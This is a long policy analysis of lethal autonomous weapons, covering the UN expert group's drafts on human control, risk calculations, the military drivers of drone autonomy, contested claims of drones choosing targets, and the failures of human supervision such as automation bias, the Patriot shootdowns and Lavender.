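Tracing means that at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must understand that others may justly hold them responsible for those effects. An army fails this condition if its engineers understand only the software and its commanders understand only the battlefield. A general who signs the "blank check" that Champagne and Tonkens describe would fail it too, unless the general knew how the weapon behaved.

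Neither condition requires a person to act at the moment of the strike. A weapon with nobody in the loop can therefore meet both conditions, and one whose operator approves every target blindly can fail them, which is an advantage over the loop terms. The weakness is that responsiveness comes in degrees. Any weapon will miss some relevant reasons, as soldiers do, and the account doesn't specify how many a weapon may miss. An army applying the account would still need concrete limits that someone could check, which the UN drafts were an attempt to supply.

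### The control measures in the December 2025 draft

The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 called for human judgement and control to ensure that both the use and the effects of these weapons comply with international law. It then listed five measures that states "should" take, among others:

- Operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, in which a human assesses the legal obligations and gives due regard to ethics.
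- Make sure that those responsible can anticipate and control the weapon's effects, including by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements it can carry out on its own.
- Prevent the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, including through machine learning during the mission.
- Make sure that people can deactivate the weapon in time, or that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
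- Confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The legal assessment is the only one of these measures that directly requires human thought. The others make that assessment effective by limiting what the weapon can do afterwards. For example, a commander's judgement that an attack is lawful in one valley on one morning means little if the weapon can leave the valley or keep operating into the afternoon.

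The measures also had gaps. The deactivation clause used "and/or", so a munition with a self-destruct timer could satisfy it even if nobody could recall it. *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* (Acheson, 2026) reports that some participants worried about the word "significantly", which would let a system make smaller changes to its own mission. Several small changes could add up to a mission very different from the one the commander approved.

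The same consultations discussed the chair's decision to move the clause on human judgement and control from the part of the draft on existing humanitarian law to the part on obligations specific to autonomous weapons. The move matters because several governments deny that control is a legal duty in its own right. Australia, for example, regards it as a means of complying with the law, so in its view an army that complied in some other way would not be required to maintain human control.

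### What survived into September 2026

The chair's draft of July 2026 kept the first four measures but dropped the fifth, the restriction on targets. Human Rights Watch lists the remaining four, including the limit on the number of engagements, in *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) and urges states to retain them. The ICRC objected to the loss of the fifth, which it interprets as limiting targets to military objectives by nature, such as tanks and warships. The December wording was looser than that, since "military objects" could include a civilian lorry that soldiers were temporarily using.

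The chair revised the text again during the final session, which ran from 31 August to 4 September. The table compares the December draft with that week's drafts and statements.

| Clause | December 2025 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Reworded as "control and human judgment", with a separate paragraph on context |
| Force of the measures | States "should" ensure control through them | Less clear: a list of measures, neither plainly mandatory nor plainly optional |
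| Human legal assessment | Part of the clause on the chain of command | Survived, as a separate clause |
| Target types, duration and area | Named as ways to limit effects | Survived |
| Number of engagements | Named as a way to limit effects | Cut from the draft that states debated on 1 September |
| Mission parameters | No "significant" change by the system without human intervention | Survived with a new threshold, "material", and a human able to authorise a change |
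| Deactivation | Timely deactivation and/or automatic self-destruction or shutdown | Survived in the 1 September draft as timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| Perimeter and "military objects" | A separate measure | Vanished by July, though a limit on area remained elsewhere |

Delegates finished the report in informal talks on the evening of 4 September. It is unclear from the debates earlier that week whether they restored the limit on the number of engagements. Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC had asked on 1 September for it to be restored, while Denmark had welcomed its removal. Norway accepted that "scale of operation" already covered the number of engagements in principle, but wanted practical guidance. If a weapon must stop after, say, three strikes until someone reauthorises it, the commander has a chance to notice that something has gone wrong.

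Changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment" means that "human" no longer describes "control". Israel supported the new order because the old one could suggest that humans keep control while the weapon operates. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls an armed force uses. Pakistan replied that people set every boundary on a weapon, so a text that attaches "human" only to judgement could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. The draft of 1 September partly met this concern by adding that human beings exercise control "directly or indirectly", which makes the word order less important than the meaning of "indirectly".

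The clause on target types, duration and area has a weakness too. The draft that states debated on 1 September required that those responsible for the weapon "can" limit its effects. The ICRC pointed out that this wording requires them to have the ability but not necessarily to use it. The United States, which opposed some of the other measures, thought "can" was too weak because the law requires people to limit the effects when necessary, whether or not a general ability to do so exists.

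The wording on changes to mission parameters is also open to interpretation. Belgium noted that the human who authorises a change could be anyone, perhaps an employee of the manufacturer with no part in the operation, and proposed requiring "a human operating the system". On 3 September the chair replaced "substantially" with "material", calling the earlier word unhelpfully ambiguous, according to the United Nations transcript. "Material" would probably be no clearer to an officer. Doubling the search area is presumably a material change, but extending it by a kilometre to follow a moving column might not be.

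The final drafts were stronger than the December draft in at least one respect. The July text required autonomous weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Some participants had regretted in January that these terms were missing. But on 3 September the chair deleted a paragraph under which states were not to make, acquire or transfer weapons incapable of lawful use. Some delegations would not accept "shall", and the chair feared that "should" would weaken existing duties.

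Governments also disagreed about how much the surviving clauses require. The ICRC considers all the measures necessary for every autonomous weapon, though the details vary. Canada, Israel and Australia regard them as options that depend on the circumstances. Hours before adoption, Türkiye stated that the references to control create no legal standard beyond existing humanitarian law, according to another United Nations transcript. It also said that the clause on mission parameters lets a weapon act autonomously within parameters that a person authorised earlier. The chair nevertheless described control and human judgment as "a requirement" when presenting the adopted report the following week, according to the United Nations transcript of that meeting. The wording could change again when states draft the instrument.

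### What the limits achieve: a worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows why the drafts limit area, time and engagements separately. A munition searches 50 square kilometres for a type of military lorry. The area contains 0.4 civilian lorries per square kilometre that resemble the target, or 20 in all, and the software mistakes 2% of them for the target. The expected number of wrongful attacks is the product of the three figures:

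50 × 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.4

On average, that is two wrongful attacks in every five missions. If the commander cuts the area to 5 square kilometres, the munition encounters only two such lorries, and the average falls to one wrongful attack in every twenty-five missions.

Limiting the search to a smaller area helps only if the commander knows roughly where the target is. If the target could be anywhere in the original 50 square kilometres, a tenth of that area has a one in ten chance of containing it. Searching all ten parts in turn would bring the number of wrongful attacks back to 0.4.

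Time matters because civilians move. Suppose ten more lorries of the same kind drive through each hour, on a road that crosses both the large area and the small one. The munition examines each lorry once.

| Area | Duration | Civilian lorries examined | Expected wrongful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km² | No traffic | 20 | 0.40 |
| 5 km² | No traffic | 2 | 0.04 |
| 50 km² | 2 hours, with traffic | 40 | 0.80 |
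| 5 km² | 2 hours, with traffic | 22 | 0.44 |
| 5 km² | 12 minutes, with traffic | 4 | 0.08 |

When there is traffic, cutting the search area by nine tenths reduces wrongful attacks by less than half, because most of the lorries drive into the area during the search. Adding a short time limit restores most of the benefit of the smaller area. Time can matter even if every lorry is parked, since a circling munition may examine the same one repeatedly. If each look carried a separate 2% risk of a wrongful attack, five looks would raise the risk to a lorry to almost 10%.

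Limiting a mission to one attack reduces the expected number of wrongful attacks only slightly, but it rules out a second one. The figure of 0.4 allows for several attacks on one mission, as when an army launches a batch of munitions under a single order. With only one attack allowed, the expected number falls to about 0.33, the chance that the software makes at least one mistake among 20 lorries.

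The improvement is much larger if the errors are correlated. Suppose the software works perfectly on 98% of days, but on the other 2% an unusual glare makes it mistake every civilian lorry for the target. The average is still 0.4 wrongful attacks per mission, but now all of them occur on one mission in fifty, with 20 on that mission. A limit of one attack reduces the average to 0.02. Limits on engagements are worth keeping because they help most against correlated errors, the failure that most worries critics of identical software.

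Restricting the type of target, for example to tanks, can be even more effective, because few civilian vehicles look like them. If there were 0.01 lookalikes per square kilometre, the original 50-square-kilometre search would produce 0.01 wrongful attacks, a quarter of the figure for lorries in the small area. The commander's judgement also stays valid for longer, because a tank remains a military objective.

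In a real war, nobody would know these inputs so precisely. The density of lorries might come from last week's drone footage, and traffic might be different this morning because of a market or an evacuation. The 2% would come from tests, and an enemy has good reason to make it wrong. Soldiers can paint military lorries to look civilian, which tempts the attacker to loosen the target profile, and they can place decoys near homes. A strike on a decoy may kill people living nearby without hitting a civilian lorry. The calculation also leaves out bystanders near a correctly identified target, who matter for proportionality.

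The research panel iPRAW calls limits in time and space "boxed autonomy". It accepts that these limits can reduce the harm from problems inside the box, but distinguishes this from predictability, a technical feature of the system that the box does not improve. In the example, the commander can change the 50 and, by restricting the target type, the 0.4, but only better engineering or easier conditions can change the 2%.

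### Can people exercise control entirely before launch?

According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, the GGE's chair asked delegations in 2025 whether the term "context-appropriate" allowed for people sometimes exercising control indirectly, before the system selects and engages a target. The arguments of Israel and Human Rights Watch show the two positions on this question most clearly.

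In the debate of 1 September 2026, Israel answered that people can exercise judgement through a weapon's design, its operating parameters, the planning of the mission and the decision to activate it. None of these requires anyone to supervise the weapon after activation. Israel also opposed wording that might call for a human determination in each use, and proposed that the text focus on whether the result is lawful, regardless of how the armed force achieves it. Singapore objected that an air-defence weapon may have only seconds to respond to an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene usefully.

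Human Rights Watch (2025) argued that people should exercise control at the time of the attack rather than long before it. Parameters set hours earlier cannot reflect what has happened since, so they cannot settle whether an attack is proportionate. The organisation also considered a kill switch insufficient, because its value depends on how much time the operator has to use it. Sri Lanka went further in September, calling the word "indirect" a critical legal loophole that would reduce human control to programming before the mission.

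Supporters of control before launch can point to weapons that armies already use. An artillery crew cannot recall a shell, and Finland noted that every weapon has a point after which nobody can abort the attack. A cruise missile may fly for an hour towards a building its users chose that morning. If the law accepts those weapons, a gap between the last human decision and the explosion cannot be unlawful in itself.

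The comparison with cruise missiles is weaker than it looks, because a cruise missile's crew knows which building it is meant to hit. The chair confirmed before the GGE adopted its report that a weapon sent against a particular formation that people have identified is not a LAWS. The dispute therefore concerns weapons whose users do not know exactly what they will hit. Those users can judge less about an attack before launch, and more can happen afterwards that would have changed their judgment.

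The ICRC told the September session that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. On this view, a commander could exercise all the required control before launch if the limits on the weapon were tight enough to keep its effects within what the commander judged lawful. But a commander who cannot foresee who will be in the area has not controlled the effects, however carefully the staff set the parameters.

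The draft said that people exercise control directly or indirectly, "provided they determine" that the use will comply with the law. Norway objected that this wording suggests a determination before activation is always enough, when the duty of constant care in Additional Protocol I may require a new assessment as circumstances change. Pakistan feared that a state could satisfy the paragraph by making its determination in good faith, regardless of its ability to restrain the weapon afterwards. It distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, the ability to act. A commander can be diligent and still have no means of stopping the weapon.

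Norway proposed that people remain able to put their judgements into effect, including when changing circumstances require a reassessment. Singapore and Finland feared that similar Irish wording would require an operator who could intervene at every moment. Norway said the wording would not require this, because people would need to be able to apply a judgement to the system only at the points where the law requires one. The United States recognised the problem and suggested a measure to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement "to the extent feasible", but what is feasible depends partly on earlier choices. For example, an army that buys a munition without a radio link can later say, truthfully, that recalling it was not feasible.

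Exercising control only before launch seems defensible when few of the facts behind the decision can change before the weapon stops, or when the changes would not affect whether an attack was lawful. Phalanx usually meets this test, and so might a munition that spends twenty minutes searching an empty stretch of sea for warships. A munition that spends two hours searching for lorries beside a busy road does not, because most of the civilians at risk in the worked example arrive after launch.

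For weapons that search for targets after launch, an army could shorten the search or keep a working link to an operator who can call off the attack. The link is less dependable because an enemy can jam it and the operator may fail to intervene due to automation bias. A short search doesn't depend on a signal or an alert operator, but the army has to know more before launching the weapon.

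## Why armed forces are giving weapons more autonomy

Three pressures lead armed forces to give weapons more autonomy. An operator can call off an attack only while the radio link to the weapon works, and in Ukraine both armies constantly jam each other's links. Some threats also arrive faster than a person can respond, and one operator cannot steer hundreds of craft at once. In response, armies often automate the flying or steering rather than the choice of target.

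### Jamming, speed and scale

The pilot of a small attack drone usually watches video from its camera and sends back steering commands by radio. A jammer transmits noise on the same frequencies, which breaks up the picture or blocks the commands. The link tends to be weakest at the end of the flight, when the drone descends behind hills and buildings and nears any jammer protecting the target. Jammers can also block satellite navigation, which affects drones that fly hundreds of kilometres with no pilot.

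Russia's attacks on Ukrainian cities combine speed and scale. On 28 August 2026 Russia launched 96 strike drones and seven jet-powered "missile drones", most of them at Kyiv, according to Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026). About 70% of the strike drones had jet engines. A drone takes five minutes to cover 15 kilometres at 180 kilometres an hour, and two minutes at 450.

Two minutes is enough for a person to approve one interception, but if each approval took ten seconds, one person would need 17 minutes to deal with all 103 craft. Nine people could do it in under two minutes, so a defender who can train and connect enough operators can keep human approval. Ships may not have that option. A supersonic missile that a ship detects 25 kilometres away, travelling at 900 metres a second, arrives in less than half a minute, which is why navies let Phalanx fire automatically.

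Ukraine has responded to the air attacks with interceptor drones, small craft that chase and destroy the attackers (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, *A war of drones*, 2026). The Ukrainian drone maker Alexander Kokhanovskyy is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that needs people only at the last step, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

### Finishing an attack that a pilot has started

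Dozens of Ukrainian units use the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, a cheap attack drone whose onboard computer takes over for the last 500 metres of flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test outside Kyiv in which the pilot selected a moving car as the target. Once the software had locked on, he let go of the control stick, and the drone, which carried no explosive, flew itself to the car.

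This kind of terminal guidance generally follows one object through a series of images. The pilot marks the object, and the software stores a description of its appearance. In each new image, the software searches for the closest match and measures how far it lies from the drone's current heading. The autopilot turns the drone to reduce the gap, and the cycle repeats until impact. The Lupynis also has a neural network, trained on hours of combat footage, that recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects. None of this needs a radio signal, so a jammer near the target no longer protects it.

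Drones that search for their own targets, such as Harpy, use similar parts to drones with terminal guidance but do a different task. With terminal guidance, a person has already looked at the target, such as a car, and its surroundings. The software can still make mistakes, for example by switching to another car that passes in front of the first, and a pilot who has lost the link cannot correct it. But at 100 kilometres an hour the last 500 metres take 18 seconds, so little else is likely to change. A searching drone may, long after launch, strike something that nobody has seen.

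The two kinds of drone can look identical. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, whose company The Fourth Law makes the Lupynis, told NPR that software can let a drone navigate, choose a target or fly towards one without a human. A manufacturer could therefore add target search largely by changing the software. In *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update*, Smith considers the gap between semi-autonomous and fully autonomous weapons narrower than most policymakers have wanted to admit. This is true of the engineering, but the legal gap is wide because it determines whether a person has judged the actual target.

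### How much armies use autonomy, and how well it works

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's former defence minister, said drones accounted for over 95% of battlefield strikes in the war (Thomas, 2026, *Drones accounting for over 95% of strikes*). This includes drones that a pilot steers all the way, so the figure shows how much Ukraine depends on drones but is little evidence of how autonomous they are.

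In March 2025, Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, estimated that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. If each attempt has the same chance of success, an army would need on average five to ten drones per hit without the guidance and fewer than two with it. The estimate did not come from a controlled trial, and new jammers or camouflage could change it within months, but even half the gain would explain why armies want the technology.

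The evidence on interceptors is thinner. According to a photograph caption in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* (2026), they have success rates "as high as 95%" with AI assistance and account for nearly 30% of aerial kills. The Ukrainian government backs the outlet, which gives no source for either number. The 95% figure is also the best result rather than the average.

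These figures all concern drones in general or systems that help a person's attack succeed. They do not measure how well a machine selects targets by itself.

### Claims that machines have selected human targets

Kokhanovskyy is also the source of the best-known Ukrainian claim. In a *New Scientist* article, which the Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates to 10 June 2026, he said that a test had taken place two years earlier. According to UNITED24 Media, ten quadcopters near Bakhmut were programmed before launch to attack whatever they found in a set area, and had no video feed or other link to an operator. People later flew other drones over the area and found that "a couple of soldiers" and a truck had been hit.

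The only public evidence for the test comes from Kokhanovskyy, who sells drones. There was no video, so nobody saw the quadcopters select targets, and other weapons along the front could have caused the damage. Even if his account is right, ten drones hit only about three targets. Bondar's estimated hit rate for drones with autonomous guidance is more than twice as high, though the conditions may have been very different. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* reports that Kokhanovskyy's company has not repeated the test.

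UNITED24 Media reports that Ukraine's defence ministry now forbids fully autonomous operation and requires people to verify targets in the final stages of an interception. It also reports that Ukraine has no official policy or framework for deploying autonomous weapons, so it is unclear who enforces the rule or can grant exceptions. According to the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, in *Україна провела випробування* (2026), a Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems and people always make the key decisions. President Zelensky has nevertheless warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

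On 6 July 2026, a small winged Russian drone heading for a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia hit a wall, and the debris killed three civilians, according to Tu.no's *Russland tester fullstendig KI-styrte angrepsdroner, mener Ukraina* (2026), which relays a *New York Times* investigation. Ukrainian investigators who examined wreckage from this attack and several others found an Nvidia minicomputer and readable, unencrypted object-recognition code, as Katola reports in *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (2026). They concluded that operators had set the drone's initial direction and that software had chosen the final target. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that experts believe these were the first deaths Russia had caused without a human in the loop.

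This evidence is stronger than Kokhanovskyy's account because the computer and code exist and the investigators could compare several wrecks, but it still comes mainly from one side in the war. Recognition code can support terminal guidance as well as target search, so finding it does not by itself show whether an operator or the drone chose the target on a particular flight. The December edition of Kryzhanivska's *Ukraine Drone Brief* (2026) reports that Russia struck Kyiv with autonomously guided drones on 2 December and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. The drones over Kyiv may not have selected their own targets, since "autonomous guidance" can refer to navigation alone.

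Russia's position in Geneva is that each state should decide what form human control takes, which could allow a drone of the kind the investigators describe.

The evidence from Libya in 2020 is weaker and does not establish that an autonomous attack took place. The UN panel of experts monitoring the arms embargo documented in its 2021 report that Kargu-2 munitions had reached the country. Many news reports inferred from the panel's account of attacks on retreating forces that a Kargu-2 had chosen and killed a person by itself. But the panel did not report such a death or publish evidence of which mode the munitions were in. The manufacturer, STM, later said that the munition could not select and attack a target unless an operator pressed a button.

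### The American build-up

On 30 September 2026 US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to spread drones and robots through all the armed services. A four-star officer will lead it, and it will have "service-like authorities" (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). This should give it some of an armed service's powers to buy equipment and develop its own specialists. It would be the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). Each service will set up its own component (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss 'generational change' of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

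The Pentagon has asked for $74 billion for drone and counter-drone technology, as part of a plan to triple spending on autonomous warfare. The figure comes from the *Wall Street Journal*, as cited in Xinhua's *U.S. defense secretary unveils new "Autonomous Warfare Command"* (2026). The request is for the whole department, not the new command's budget, and it includes craft that people steer and defences against drones. It therefore does not show how much the Pentagon will spend on weapons that select their own targets.

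Hegseth justified the command mainly by the need to buy and adapt equipment faster. He said Ukraine showed the value of a system built to adapt, not that one type of drone wins wars. The department says it has already delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for its 2026 campaign against Iran (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026).

A temporary team called Project Agincourt is preparing the command. Its leaders, Owen West and Max Strasiser, set the deadlines in a one-page memo of 30 November, which Vincent reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026) two days later:

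- by 4 December 2026, send guidance to the armed forces and direct the services on careers in robotics
- by 31 December, confer with Congress about the command's proposed powers
- by 7 January 2027, nominate a commander
- by 1 October 2027, reach an initial operating capability

A new combatant command of this kind needs authorisation from Congress. West and Strasiser wrote that if Congress does not pass legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", so much of the work could start anyway. But Mark Cancian of CSIS, in *Reshaping Defense* (2026), expects all of Hegseth's September initiatives to face a long process.

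According to the memo, the command's approved mission is building large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems quickly and "winning the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap weapons. The mission does not require machines to select targets. But an organisation that fields thousands of cheap craft will soon run short of people to fly them, which will give its commander a strong reason to ask for more autonomy.

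### What outsiders know about China

China publishes much less about its programmes. Its 2019 defence white paper described "intelligent warfare" as approaching. In 2020 a state-owned electronics group tested a truck with 48 tubes for launching small attack drones, and in September 2025 the military displayed uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and submarines at a parade in Beijing. This is good evidence that China wants to field uncrewed craft in large numbers, but it does not show whether a person chooses each target, because a drone launched in a swarm can either fly to coordinates that people have set or search for targets itself. Estimates of how far China has automated target selection therefore depend heavily on guesses about software.

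### Does restraint mean defeat?

Supporters of autonomy often argue that an army that insists on human decisions will lose to one that does not. Azhnyuk says that AI can make a force "10,000 times more effective", but he gives no measurement. Andrew Hoskins, a professor at the University of Edinburgh, told UNITED24 Media that a country facing an existential threat will use whatever means it can. Hoskins is probably right about what governments will do. Whether limiting autonomy would make them lose a war depends on what each pressure to adopt it requires.

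| Situation | What could meet the pressure | Must a machine select the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Jamming, with the target already in view | Terminal guidance, or control through a cable | No |
| Jamming on the way to a distant fixed target | Navigation without satellites | No |
| Jamming, with a moving target still to find | Relay aircraft or satellite links, if they survive | Sometimes |
| A missile seconds from a ship | Automatic fire | Yes |
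| A hundred drones approaching a city | More operators and automatic steering | Only if operators run out of time |
| Launching hundreds of long-range drones | Targets and routes that people set beforehand | No |

Ukraine already relies on several of the alternatives. Both armies fly drones controlled through a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect. The cable adds weight, can snag or break, and limits the range, so it does not replace radio everywhere. Terminal guidance covers many of the remaining cases because the pilot needs the control link only until the drone locks onto its target. Kryzhanivska reported in August that Zelensky wants to raise long-range launches from more than 300 a day to 1,000. That is mostly a problem of production and navigation, because planners can choose a fixed target such as a refinery days in advance.

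The argument for autonomy is strongest for mobile targets far behind the front. A rocket launcher may fire and drive away before a pilot can find it, and an enemy can jam or shoot down the aircraft that relay control signals. An army that refuses to use munitions that search for targets on their own will let some launchers escape, and those launchers may kill its soldiers and civilians. Harpy has been able to search for radars this way for decades, so regulators mainly face the question of how tightly to limit the area, duration and targets of a search, rather than whether to permit any search.

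Missile defence also needs machines to select targets, but the objections are weaker because the targets are usually uncrewed. Using interceptors against drones over a city is a similar case. The main danger is that the software mistakes a crewed aircraft for a drone. An army can reduce this risk by closing the airspace or by requiring human approval to attack anything that does not clearly match a drone.

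Competition can still push armies further than these needs justify. Since terminal guidance and target search can run on the same hardware, neither side can easily tell whether the other is holding back, and each may prepare for the worst. Investigators in Zaporizhzhia could read the code only because nobody had encrypted it. An army that tolerates more mistakes can also attack where a more careful opponent has to wait for a communications link or better information.

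A rule requiring a person to approve every attack would therefore make armed forces less effective, above all ships under missile attack. A ban on machines selecting people as targets would have a much smaller effect, since almost none of the situations in the table require machines to do that. It would still have some effect in Ukraine, where drones are used to hunt individual soldiers and an army short of pilots could use machines to search trenches under jamming. That is also where a machine would most often have to tell a fighter from someone who is wounded or surrendering.

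## How well people supervise AI in targeting

Requiring a person to approve each attack protects civilians only if that person would reject the wrong ones. Witnesses told Congress in September 2026 that human approval may not be enough, as Oliverio reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026). One way to test whether reviewers control the result is to ask whether the army would have struck the same targets without them.

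### Three ways supervision fails

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, distinguish two forms. In errors of commission, people act on the machine's wrong advice, and in errors of omission, they fail to act because the machine raised no alert. In both cases, the reviewer could have noticed the problem but relied on the machine.

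Loss of situational awareness means that the reviewer doesn't know what is happening around the target or what the machine is doing. Automation often causes it by taking over the tasks that used to keep people informed. Even a sceptical reviewer with plenty of time cannot correct an error that the available information doesn't reveal.

Under time pressure, even a sceptical and well-informed reviewer cannot finish checking before the decision is due.

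Each cause needs a different remedy. Training might reduce automation bias, but it won't supply a missing satellite image or lengthen a ten-second deadline. Teaching operators to distrust machines can also backfire by leading them to reject good advice, which is called algorithm aversion. In 1988 the Aegis combat system on the American cruiser USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification under extreme stress and shot the plane down, killing 290 people.

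### The Patriot attacks of 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system whose computer tracks and classifies aircraft and missiles. Depending on the mode, either the crew fires the interceptors or the system fires unless the crew stops it. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three airmen.

On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado returning to base. The computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, so the crew believed that they were under attack. They had about a minute to decide. A British board of inquiry found several contributing causes:

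- The computer's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad.
- The Tornado did not answer the battery's electronic identification signal, probably because of a fault on board.
- The battery's communications equipment had not arrived, so the crew lacked the wider picture of the airspace.
- The US Army had trained crews to react quickly and trust the system, with little practice in spotting false alarms.

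The board thought that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its course changed. All three kinds of failure contributed, and fixing one might have prevented the shootdown. A crew with a working link to headquarters could have learned that a Tornado was on its way home, however much they trusted the computer.

On 2 April a Patriot battery shot down a US Navy Hornet. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), the system had displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer told the crew to bring the launchers to ready, which was not an order to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and launched. This was mainly a loss of situational awareness, since the people in charge did not realise that their order would trigger a launch.

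The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that allied aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties while Patriot had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. The designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, but nearly everything in the sky was friendly. If the software had wrongly flagged one sortie in 2,000 as a missile, crews would have seen about 20 false alarms and nine real missiles. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. John Hawley, an army psychologist who had studied Patriot for decades, warned in 2017 that people are poor at watching a mostly reliable machine for long periods and stepping in at the right moment. Giving operators more formal control would therefore achieve little unless the job also kept them engaged.

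### Experiments on automation bias

Investigations like these begin with a disaster, so they cannot measure how often people accept bad advice. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) describes an experiment designed to measure this. In 2022, Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia.

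Participants decided whether pictured aircraft were friendly or hostile by checking the wings and tail against a guide. After five practice rounds, they had seven or ten seconds for each of ten pictures, some partly hidden. In most rounds they then saw a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" and could change their answer. The screen described the adviser as either extensively tested or still in testing. The researchers randomized whether the advice was correct.

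Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make soldiers more confident in it without making them better at judging it.

In May 2025 Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis covered the easier pictures, where participants could verify the answer themselves. The predicted chance of switching to the AI's answer when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the comparison group (15.0% to 21.3%).

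The researchers call this the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. The result is encouraging, but it does not show that military training caused the difference. During practice, the cadets answered 77% of questions correctly, against 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, the public did barely better than guessing, and people who are guessing have good reason to follow advice. The analysis adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets may also have differed in motivation, and they took the test three years after the public.

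Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups failed to switch to correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, which they interpret as high algorithm aversion. This probably overstates the problem, because the count seems to include rounds in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The cadets' figure is based on 516 trials, which is about the total number of easier rounds in which they saw AI advice.

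The experiment's task was easier than reviewing real targets in two ways. Participants committed to an answer before they saw the advice, whereas an analyst using targeting software usually sees the machine's proposal first. The advice was also wrong about half the time, which gave participants reason to stay alert. David Lyell and Enrico Coiera reported in a 2016 review, which Kahn and colleagues cite, that people made more automation-bias errors when a system was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. More accurate software may therefore make fewer wrong proposals but leave people less likely to catch them. The experiment did not test errors of omission, and its participants were cadets rather than experienced targeting officers.

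### Lavender in Gaza

The best-known allegations about hurried review concern Lavender, an Israeli system that rates how likely people in Gaza are to be militants. In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* and the Hebrew site *Local Call* published accounts from six Israeli intelligence officers, who said that early in the war Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. One officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers said the army had checked a sample and knew that about 10% of the identifications were wrong.

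The army denied using an AI system to identify militants or predict who was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said analysts had to examine each target independently. Kahn and colleagues also consider the early reports that reviews lasted seconds "likely incorrect". Citing later reporting by the *Washington Post*, they say the use of Lavender reflected the levels of confidence Israeli commanders accepted.

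Outsiders would need the army's records of review times and rejected proposals to establish how carefully analysts checked Lavender's proposals. If analysts confirmed only that a person was male, as the officers say, they could catch almost none of the important errors, because being male does not make someone a fighter. If commanders set the confidence threshold at which Lavender marked someone, they influenced the number of civilians on the list more than any analyst who reviewed it. A lower threshold adds more names, and more of them are likely to be wrong.

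### What a quick review achieves

Suppose software nominates 1,000 targets and 100 are wrong. Reviewers catch 20 of the wrong ones and reject no correct ones. They approve 980 targets, of which 80 are wrong, so the review reduces the error rate from 10% to about 8.2%. The invented numbers below show how the result changes with the reviewers' skill, and with a second reviewer who misses errors independently of the first.

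| Review | Approvals | Wrong targets approved | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100 | 10.0% |
| One reviewer, who catches 20% of errors | 980 | 80 | 8.2% |
| Two reviewers, who each catch 20% | 964 | 64 | 6.6% |
| One reviewer, who catches 80% | 920 | 20 | 2.2% |
| Two reviewers, who each catch 80% | 904 | 4 | 0.4% |

One careful reviewer does far better than two hasty ones, but needs more time. A thousand reviews take 5.6 hours at 20 seconds each and 167 hours, or about 21 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. The extra time helps only if reviewers have useful evidence to check, since ten minutes with an out-of-date photograph may reveal no more than 20 seconds would.

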